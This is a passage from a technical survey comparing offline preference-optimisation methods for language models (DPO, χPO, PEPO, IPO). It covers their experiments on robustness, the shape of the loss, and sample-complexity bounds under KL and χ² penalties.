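| Old | Explicit reward model | The policy is a poor reward model |
| Fresh | Implicit reward | Fresh responses help without a better judge |
| Fresh | None, only a KL penalty | DPO fails to restrain the policy where it has no data |
| Fresh | Explicit reward model | The combined effect of fresh responses and a better judge |
| Fresh | The true source of preferences | The combined effect plus new information |

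The difference between the last two rows would measure the value of the missing information. Earlier work has covered parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues found that explicit labels on old responses closed about half the gap, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses the case of fresh labels. Their results can't be combined, however, because the models, data and numbers of samples differ.

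A second experiment would extend Tang and colleagues' replay test, which trained an identical copy of the starting model on the saved batches. The new experiment would use the same batches, in order, to train a model with a different starting point. If this model did as well as the first, a sequence of gradually improving responses would be enough, and developers could publish such sequences as fixed datasets. If it did much worse, that would suggest a policy has to train on its own mistakes.

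Testing the generation–verification hypothesis requires a task where the dataset covers every possible answer and judging an answer is still easier than writing one. One possibility is finding the smaller prime factor of a product of two primes below 100. There are only 25 possible answers, so a dataset could compare all of them for every training problem, and checking an answer takes a single division. If fresh samples still improved performance on new problems, poor coverage couldn't be the reason.

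## Do cautious objectives work on real language models?

χPO needs no fresh responses. According to its theory, changing one line of DPO's code should be enough to learn more from the same pairs. On a real model, caution could help in two ways. It could raise the best score that a policy reaches, or it could keep the score from falling when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. The evidence that it prevents the fall is much stronger than the evidence that it raises the peak.

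### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summaries. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned for summarisation, and used the same learning rate and other settings, except those specific to one method. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates and standard errors, averaging the win rates over three runs with different random seeds. An epoch is one pass over the data.

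| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and both methods score best there. The 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no evidence that χPO has better peak performance than DPO.

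In the other rows, χPO is much more robust than DPO. After four epochs with β = 0.05, χPO has lost 8.5 points and DPO 17.8. With β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time. In a two-epoch run measured every 250 steps, DPO peaked about halfway through the first epoch and then declined, whereas χPO improved smoothly and levelled off in the second epoch.

At the same β, the χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy. This complicates the comparison, because equal values of β don't restrain the two methods equally. As calculated earlier, χPO fits the same preference with a far smaller change in the responses' probabilities. Both values of β in the table are below the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues chose for DPO, and a stronger penalty might have kept DPO from getting worse over four epochs. Huang and colleagues call χPO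 robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in their results differ by only a factor of ten.

Robustness is still useful to a developer who doesn't know the right β or when to stop training, but it doesn't directly measure sample efficiency. χPO's theorem describes how regret falls as the number of pairs grows, while this experiment varied the number of epochs and the penalty, not the number of pairs.

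### When another model wrote the responses

The theorem also assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. The TL;DR experiment departs from this assumption, since the summaries came from OpenAI's models and Reddit users, not from Pythia. UltraFeedback departs further because its responses came from a mix of models.

Barla and colleagues use a simulation to show that χPO can fail when the reference policy is very different from the data-generating policy. There are three possible responses. The best has an average reward of 1.5, and the other two have 1. The data-generating policy gives the best response 93% of the time, so it appears often in the dataset. When the reference policy was the same as the data-generating policy, χPO and the researchers' own method, PEPO, both did better than DPO. They then kept the data-generating policy but switched to a reference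 policy that gives one of the worse responses 99.95% of the time and the best one 0.025% of the time. PEPO still learned to give the best response, but χPO and DPO did not.

DPO and χPO failed for different reasons. DPO can overrate one of the poor responses because few comparisons include them. χPO treats the best response as untested because the reference policy rarely produces it.

More data wouldn't help χPO here, even if there were enough to determine all three average rewards exactly. Always giving the best response would raise the average reward by 0.5, but with β = 0.001, as in the simulation, it would incur a χ² penalty of about 2. The optimal policy under this penalty gives the best response only about 12% of the time. A smaller β would fix this, but it would also weaken the protection against responses that really are untested. The example is extreme, since few developers would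 choose a reference policy so unlike their data, but a milder mismatch distorts the penalty in the same way.

### Agreement between separately trained policies

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) estimates uncertainty from the data instead of from the reference policy. It splits the pairs into L equal, non-overlapping subsets and trains a separate policy on each. The policies share one frozen network, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds about 0.5 to 1.5% to the network's size.

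Each policy minimises a slightly altered DPO loss. With D as the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses,

loss = −log σ(D + λ)

A positive λ lets the policy fit a verdict with a smaller reward gap. In the theory, λ depends on how often the subset compares the two responses, and it makes k wins in m comparisons count as a win rate of k/(m + 2) instead of k/m. Three wins out of four count as 50% instead of 75%, and the estimated reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0. For 300 wins out of 400, the gap falls only from 1.10 to 1.08. In the experiments on language models, λ was 0.1 for every pair, and changing it made little difference.

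The policies come together when PEPO generates a response. Apart from an adjustment that puts their scores on a common scale, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to one:

| Response | First policy | Second policy | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| b | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
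| c | 10% | 35% | 10% | 13% |

Response a gains because the policies agree on it. Disagreement suggests that there is little data, since a few lucky wins in one subset are unlikely to recur in another. But the policies all start from the same network and may share its mistakes, which taking the minimum doesn't remove.

For problems with |X| prompts and |A| possible responses, Barla and colleagues prove that the number of pairs PEPO needs is of order

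C(π*) × exp(R) × |X| × |A|² / ε²

where R is the range of rewards and C(π*) is the comparison policy's coverage under the data-generating policy. The learner doesn't have to know either the coverage or that policy. In the same setting, and with C(π*) unknown, χPO's guarantee becomes

C(π*)² × exp(2R) × |X| × |A| / ε²

and it still requires the reference policy to have written the data. PEPO's number grows more slowly with coverage but faster with the number of responses. With one prompt, 20 responses and R = 1, and leaving out ε and constants, the formulas give about 2,200 for PEPO and 590 for χPO when C = 2. When C = 50, they give 54,000 and 370,000. For language, neither is informative. Even for responses of two tokens, |A|² is about 6 × 10^18.

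The proof also needs a large ensemble. PEPO is pessimistic only if, for each response, at least one policy underestimates it. The theorem ensures this with L = 3.5 × log(|X||A|²/δ) policies, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For one prompt (|X| = 1), 20 responses (|A| = 20) and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 32 policies, while the experiments on language models used two to four.

### PEPO on UltraFeedback

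Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, then used Llama 3 70B to judge each model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts against those of the model it had started from. The resulting win rates can't be compared with scores against GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
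| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

The table compares each method's score at its best epoch, so PEPO's lead of about five points over χPO is better evidence of a higher best score than anything in χPO's own experiment. But each method was trained only once, and the standard errors reflect only the variation between prompts.

The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Barla and colleagues tried three ensemble sizes for PEPO but list only one setting for χPO, β = 0.1. In their version of Liu and colleagues' method, they applied the supervised loss to both the preferred and the rejected responses, to approximate the data-generating policy. Liu and colleagues apply it only to the preferred responses, so the low scores in the last column are weak evidence about the original method.

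χPO had mixed results in this outside test. It tied with the supervised variant on Llama and beat it by ten points on Mistral. The table omits plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether χPO's one-line change helped. The failed replication in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, mentioned earlier, is less favourable.

In the training curves, plain DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every starting model. PEPO's win rate rose and then held steady, provided the ensemble was large enough, which meant three policies for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models.

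Larger ensembles made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy learned from fewer pairs. In a simulation with 20 possible responses, three policies also worked best, and larger ensembles learned more slowly. This is a drawback for a method meant to make better use of scarce data. Barla and colleagues suggest that overlapping subsets might waste less data, but their proof requires independent subsets.

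### The cost of generating responses

PEPO's training takes no more compute than DPO's, since the policies together process each pair once per epoch. With four policies training in parallel, an epoch took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6. However, PEPO needs more compute than DPO whenever someone uses the trained model.

To sample exactly from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns it, divided by the probability under the member that generated it. In the table with responses a, b and c, this accepts 75% of draws. It accepts long responses much less often, because the policies rarely assign similar probabilities to the same wording. As training went on, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and the sampler usually reached its limit of about 16 attempts.

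Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster version for their main results. It takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each token, so it never has to reject a whole response, although every policy must still process every token. This version is even more pessimistic, because the minimum can come from a different policy at each token. If one policy gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.5, both give the pair a probability of 0.4, but the product of the minimums is only 0.25 before rescaling.

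A third version takes the policies' average probability and subtracts a multiple η of their standard deviation. On one A100 processor, answering and judging the benchmark's prompts took about 1.25 hours with the token-level version, 4 hours with this one and 80 hours with exact sampling.

The third version had a higher win rate than DPO and the token-level method. The theory sets η = √(L − 1), which is about 1.4 for three policies, but η = 0.1 worked better in practice. This smaller value makes the rule close to a plain average. Averaging several models often improves predictions even without pessimism, so some of PEPO's gain may come from using an ensemble.

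PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights. Barla and colleagues consider it suitable only as the last stage of training, because a later stage would have no ordinary model to start from.

### Stopping before the decline

If DPO's win rate rises and then falls, a developer could try to stop at the peak. Barla and colleagues tested the obvious rule, stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, and found that it picked a worse version of the model than the best one available. Versions with a higher held-out loss often had higher win rates.

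DPO's loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that it can rise even as the policy ranks more pairs correctly. Accuracy on held-out pairs isn't a reliable guide either, since He et al. saw it keep rising after the win rate had started to fall.

Developers can sometimes use early stopping, although Barla and colleagues rule it out because they say developers can't monitor the quality of responses during training. They themselves generated and judged answers after every epoch, which took about half an hour on a newer processor. A developer could do the same with a separate set of prompts and keep the best version, but an outside judge brings in preferences that aren't in the dataset. Someone who has only the original pairs could use a reward model fitted to them, at the risk that its errors grow as the policy moves away from the data. A method whose response quality doesn't decline during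 training is most useful in this situation.

### Losses that stop pushing

The shape of the loss can also make an objective cautious. Unlike DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss stops decreasing once the reward gap reaches its target.

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse this difference using the loss's curvature, c, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. If a policy's average loss is within ε of the minimum, the mean squared error in its reward gaps is at most 2ε/c. When c is small, a policy can have a loss close to the minimum and still have large errors in its reward gaps.

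For the squared loss (D − 1)², c is 2 everywhere. For the logistic loss, c = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the verdict, so c is 0.25 when p is 50% but 0.0099 when p is 99%. An excess loss of 0.001 allows a typical error in the reward gap of 0.03 under the squared loss, and of 0.45 under the logistic loss when p is 99%.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound on the distance between the learned policy π and the target policy π*, the one that minimises the expected loss on every pair. With β = 1,

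KL divergence between π* and π ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ exp(G) × Cε/c

C measures how well the data cover the target. G is the largest log probability ratio between two responses under any policy in the class, measured relative to the reference policy if the loss includes one. The bound assumes that the model can represent the target.

They tested the two losses on the TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, with and without the reference policy in the loss. A Gemini 1.0 Ultra model compared the results with the starting model's summaries. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each version and used 0.1 for the logistic loss, where it did best, and 0.5 for the squared loss, where the choice hardly mattered. At the end of training, they measured the average log ratio on the last batch of pairs and the curvature at that point:

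| Loss | Reference policy in the loss | Log ratio | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | Yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

A log ratio of 73.2 means that DPO had changed the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of more than 10^31, compared with about 108 for IPO. The term exp(G) makes the bound useless for values as large as DPO's. A useless bound doesn't prove that a policy is bad, but in this case both logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved at a similar rate at first and kept their gains.

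Including the reference policy improved results slightly but consistently with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, it did not clearly change the scores against the starting model. In a direct comparison, judges slightly preferred the version without the reference policy early on and the version with it after about 5,000 steps, when both had already collapsed.

The squared loss gains stability by using a less realistic model of how judges choose. With many verdicts on each pair, it fits a gap of 0.5 when a response wins 75% of the time and 0.98 when it wins 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps are 1.1 and 4.6, so the squared loss understates how much better a clear winner is. IPO's advantage over DPO was also smaller in He and colleagues' separately tuned offline runs, where IPO was ahead on UltraFeedback but nearly level with DPO on HH-RLHF.

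Early in training, the two losses are more alike than they look. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) approximates offline losses by a quadratic around the starting point, where the reward gap D is zero. For the logistic loss, this gives (D − 2)²/8 plus a constant. DPO therefore behaves at first like a squared loss with a target of 2, which widens the gap but also limits its growth. The approximation breaks down as the gap approaches the target, because the logistic loss has no minimum there.

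Even a squared loss doesn't keep the whole policy near its reference, because it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Agarwal and colleagues saw both probabilities fall under the squared loss, though far less than under the logistic loss.

The squared loss therefore held up under long training without any measure of which responses the data cover. This makes χPO's robustness harder to interpret. With β = 0.05, χPO's loss also becomes nearly flat once training has made the preferred response about 100 times as likely. This alone may explain why χPO's performance declined less than DPO's over four epochs, even if its penalty poorly reflects which responses the judges compared.

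## How the choice of goal changes the number of comparisons needed

Theorists who study the same algorithms can reach different conclusions because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues judge a policy π by its average reward, J(π). Many others subtract the KL penalty and judge it by

J_β(π) = J(π) − β × KL divergence between π and π_ref

Whether a method succeeds can depend on the choice of goal. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, DPO's penalised loss is infinite because its policy gives 10% of its probability to a response the reference policy never gives. But if that response has reward 0 and the others have reward 1, the loss in average reward is only 0.1.

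The right measure depends on why the penalty is there. Barla and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve what the model learned before preference training. On that view, moving away from the reference policy is a real loss, and the goal should include it. If the penalty is there only to guard against overoptimization, developers care only about the reward.

### Why penalised regret can fall faster

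The derivation of DPO already contains the key fact. It rewrote the penalised objective for a prompt in terms of π_r, the best policy under the penalty:

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL divergence between π and π_r

Since π_r itself achieves β log Z(x), the penalised regret is

J_β(π_r) − J_β(π) = β × KL divergence between π and π_r

Penalised regret is therefore β times a distance from the target policy. *Beyond Pessimism* proves the same identity for games between two policies and combines it with a standard inequality. If the estimated rewards are off by at most e on every response, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and π_r is at most e²/(2β²), so the penalised regret is at most e²/(2β). Since e typically shrinks as 1/√n, this bound on the regret shrinks as 1/n.

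Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 0.02, and β = 0.1. A learner with little data estimates the size of the gap correctly but gets its sign wrong. If the goal is reward alone, the best policy always gives the better response and the learner always gives the worse one, so the regret is 0.02. If the goal includes the penalty, the best policy gives the better response 55% of the time and the learner gives it 45% of the time, so the penalised regret is 0.002.

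With four times as many comparisons, the learner could detect gaps half as large. If the true gap is now 0.01 and the learner makes the same mistake, the regret in reward halves to 0.01, while the penalised regret falls by three quarters, to 0.0005. The penalised objective is smooth and nearly flat around its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum lowers it very little.

### Where the fast rate begins

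PEPO, the ensemble method of the previous section, has a guarantee that includes both rates. Leaving out constants and factors that don't depend on β, coverage or n, Barla and colleagues prove that

penalised regret ≤ the smaller of √(C/n) and C_∞/(βn)

C is the comparison policy's usual coverage coefficient, and C_∞ is its largest single probability ratio. If both equal 10 and β = 0.05, the two parts are:

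| Pairs | Slow part, √(C/n) | Fast part, C_∞/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 4,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 16,000 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The two parts cross at n = C/β², which is 4,000 pairs here. At that point both equal β, so the fast rate helps only developers who want a penalised regret below β. The crossing comes later if the two coverage measures differ. For the earlier policy that splits its answers between a common response and a rare one, C = 50.5 and C_∞ = 100, so they cross at about 79,000 pairs.

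The smaller β is, the more pairs are needed before the advantage appears. With C = C_∞ = 10, the crossing moves from 4,000 pairs at β = 0.05 to 100,000 at β = 0.01 and 10 million at β = 0.001. This happens because the policy depends on r/β, so dividing β by ten magnifies every reward error tenfold. In the example with two responses, when β = 0.001, the best policy and the learner's policy each choose one response almost every time. The penalised regret is then 0.02, the same as without a penalty.

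The fast rate also doesn't help much if reward is all that matters. If the data came from the reference policy, a comparison policy's KL divergence is at most log C, so its regret in reward is at most its penalised regret plus β log C. With β = 0.05 and C = 10, the extra term is 0.115, and no amount of data removes it. Setting β = ε/(2 log C) and reducing the penalised regret to ε/2 would bring the total down to ε, but the fast part then requires 4C log C/ε² pairs, which again grows as 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is about 9,200 pairs, compared with 1,000 from the slow part.

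So a paper that reports a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε doesn't contradict χPO's theorem, which requires 1/ε², because the two results are for different learning tasks.

### Whether a KL penalty can replace pessimism

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies how much coverage the fast rate needs with and without pessimism, which might seem redundant if the penalty already keeps the policy near its reference. In the paper's main setting, the learner sees noisy numerical rewards for responses from the reference policy, and the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. An appendix extends the analysis to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

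The analysis starts from the fact that penalised regret is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error. This average is taken over responses from an unknown policy between the target policy and the learned one, so an ordinary reward estimate needs data that cover all such policies. A pessimistic estimate, which never exceeds the true reward, needs data that cover only the target policy, because the average is then largest under that policy.

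Overrating a rare response can cause much more penalised regret than underrating it by the same amount, because the learned policy then gives that response more often. Suppose β = 0.1, all responses have the same true reward, and the learner misjudges only one response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time. If the learner overrates it by 0.3, its probability rises to 17% and the penalised regret is 0.033. If the learner underrates it by 0.3, its probability falls to 0.05% and the regret is 0.0008, about one-fortieth as much.

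With pessimism, the number of samples needed is of order D²/(βε), times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. D² is a version of single-policy coverage that takes account of what responses have in common. In one of their examples it stays below 12 however rare the best response is, because two common responses reveal the value of its features. For numerical rewards, they also prove that some problems require at least order

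C × the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε²

samples, whatever the algorithm. The switch between the two terms comes at ε = β, just as in PEPO's bound. Earlier proofs for pessimistic methods missed the fast rate because the penalty cancelled out of their calculations, leaving the average error instead of its square.

Zhao and colleagues show that if the goal contains a χ² penalty instead, order 1/(βε) samples are enough, with no pessimism or coverage condition, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The result holds for both rewards and comparisons. χPO's mixed penalty also meets the result's requirements, because its penalty function curves at least as strongly as χ² everywhere.

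That sounds better than it is. With β = 0.05, a policy with C = 200 incurs a χ² penalty of about 5, when the whole range of rewards is 1. The goal rules out such policies, so the learner doesn't have to learn about them. If the goal is reward alone, coverage matters again, through the bias term βC(π*) in χPO's guarantee.

Another variant swaps the two policies in the KL divergence. This "forward" KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so it penalizes a policy more for dropping those responses than for adopting new ones. If a policy moves half its probability to a response that the reference gives once in a billion times, the usual divergence is 9.7 but the forward one is only 0.69. Pessimism probably matters more here, and the known guarantee relies on it.

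In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) assume numerical rewards and single-policy coverage. For finite lists of prompts and responses, their pessimistic method needs order C²/(βε) samples, multiplied by the number of prompts and the number of responses. Their lower bound has the same form without C², but its proof uses a uniform reference policy, where coverage is good, so the true dependence on coverage is unknown. For two responses, they also prove that regret can't fall faster than the smaller of 1/(βn) and 1/√n, so here too the rate slows to 1/√n when regularisation is weak.

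The strongest case for dropping pessimism comes from work on games. In *Beyond Pessimism*, two policies compete, each with its own KL penalty, and the data contain noisy scores, such as human preferences, for pairs of responses. The method fits these scores by least squares and computes the equilibrium as if the fit were exact. Its regret is of order (1/β + 1/β³) × C_uni/n, whereas an earlier pessimistic method had a guarantee of order 1/√n.

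The proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. If the estimate is too high for a against b, it is too low for b against a by the same amount. When both players deviate from the equilibrium, the errors in estimating how their deviations perform against each other cancel, so the data don't need to cover the learned policy.

But C_uni measures unilateral coverage, which includes every possible deviation by one player. For a language model, this is nearly as demanding as all-policy coverage unless many responses share features. Assuming this coverage removes much of the need for pessimism. The factor of 1/β³ is also large. At β = 0.05, the proof's main factor, 2/β + 10/β³, is about 80,000.

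*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to m players who each receive a separate numerical reward. Its coverage condition lets one player deviate while the others follow the reference policy. Developers can check this condition because they know the reference policy, whereas checking coverage of an unknown equilibrium would require finding it first. Regret for a Nash equilibrium, in which players act independently, falls as 1/n but includes a factor of exp(m/β), which is about 2 × 10^17 for two players and β = 0.05. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows players to coordinate, the guarantee falls only as 1/√n.

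The same kind of factor appears in ordinary preference learning when a learner uses its estimates as they are. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/ε rate from comparisons under single-policy coverage without pessimism, both for Bradley-Terry preferences and for general ones. The proof relies on the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy changes a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Data that cover one candidate therefore cover all the others to some extent. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

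The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Result | Feedback | Coverage | Pessimism | Samples needed | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, usual KL | Rewards or comparisons | Single-policy | Yes | D²/(βε) | Nearly, with C in place of D² |
| Zhao and colleagues, χ² | Rewards or comparisons | None | No | 1/(βε) | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, forward KL | Rewards | Single-policy | Yes | C² × prompts × responses/(βε) | Except for C² |
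| *Beyond Pessimism* | Noisy pairwise scores | Unilateral | No | (1/β + 1/β³) × C_uni/ε | No |
| Chen and Zhang, Nash equilibrium | Rewards | Unilateral, around the reference | No | m × exp(m/β) × C_uni/(βε) | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | Single-policy | No | 1/ε, times a factor exponential in 1/β | No |

A KL penalty can replace pessimism in a proof, but at the values of β that developers use, the proof then usually requires an enormous number of comparisons. With pessimism, the requirement depends on how well the data cover the desired policy instead of on a worst-case factor.

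### The exponential cost of large reward gaps

Guarantees for comparison data often contain another exponential factor, e^R, where R is the range of the true rewards. This factor is unrelated to β and arises because large reward gaps are hard to measure by counting wins, as noted earlier.

Dividing an error in a win probability by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, p(1 − p), gives the corresponding error in the reward gap. The slope is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. For a large gap R, the slope is roughly e^(−R), so dividing by it multiplies the error by about e^R, which is about 7 for R = 2 and 22,000 for R = 10.

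Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this scaling is real and not just a product of loose proofs. If two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the data compare each only with a bad response of reward 0, the first loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 8,100. Telling them apart from such data takes tens of thousands of labels, although judges comparing them directly would prefer the better one 73% of the time.

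The SE-POPO algorithm trains in stages and compares new responses with those of the policy from the previous stage, which keeps the reward gaps small. The number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially in R. By a rough calculation, measuring a gap of 10 directly with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million comparisons, while measuring it as ten steps of 1 takes about 51,000 in total for the same overall standard error.

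SE-POPO collects new labels, so it doesn't solve the offline problem. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable offline. But the conjecture concerns the worst case, and a fixed dataset may already contain the intermediate steps. UltraFeedback probably contains many of them, since its answers come from 17 models of varying quality. As ML-RDPO's guarantee showed, numerical ratings can also avoid the problem if their errors don't grow with the gap.

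The size of R depends on the task. Labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of the TL;DR comparisons, as expected if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.9. Questions with one correct answer can produce much larger gaps. The bounds use the reward range over all responses a model might give, including gibberish, rather than the typical gap in the dataset.

### Why the formulas don't give dataset sizes

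The estimate that PEPO's two rates cross at 4,000 pairs leaves out the reward range and the numbers of prompts and responses. When these factors are included, the rates cross at about 4.3 million pairs for one prompt, 20 responses and R = 1. Raising R to 10 moves the crossing to 35 billion pairs. Yet developers get useful results on ordinary text from 60,000 pairs.

The pessimistic margins that the proofs rely on are similarly large. Suppose there is one prompt, with 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forward-KL algorithm of Zhao and colleagues then subtracts 0.52 from the average rating of a response that has been rated 100 times. A developer who followed the formula would discard most of the information in those ratings.

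Like the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, these numbers describe worst cases, but the formulas do show how requirements change. For example, halving the permitted regret quadruples the data needed under the slow rate and doubles it under the fast one.

Upper bounds should be compared with care, even just to rank methods. A smaller upper bound for one method may only mean that someone found a better proof. To show that one method needs less data than another, theorists also need a lower bound for the other method on the same problem and under the same measure of success. Huang and colleagues have such a result for χPO and DPO when success is measured by reward alone.
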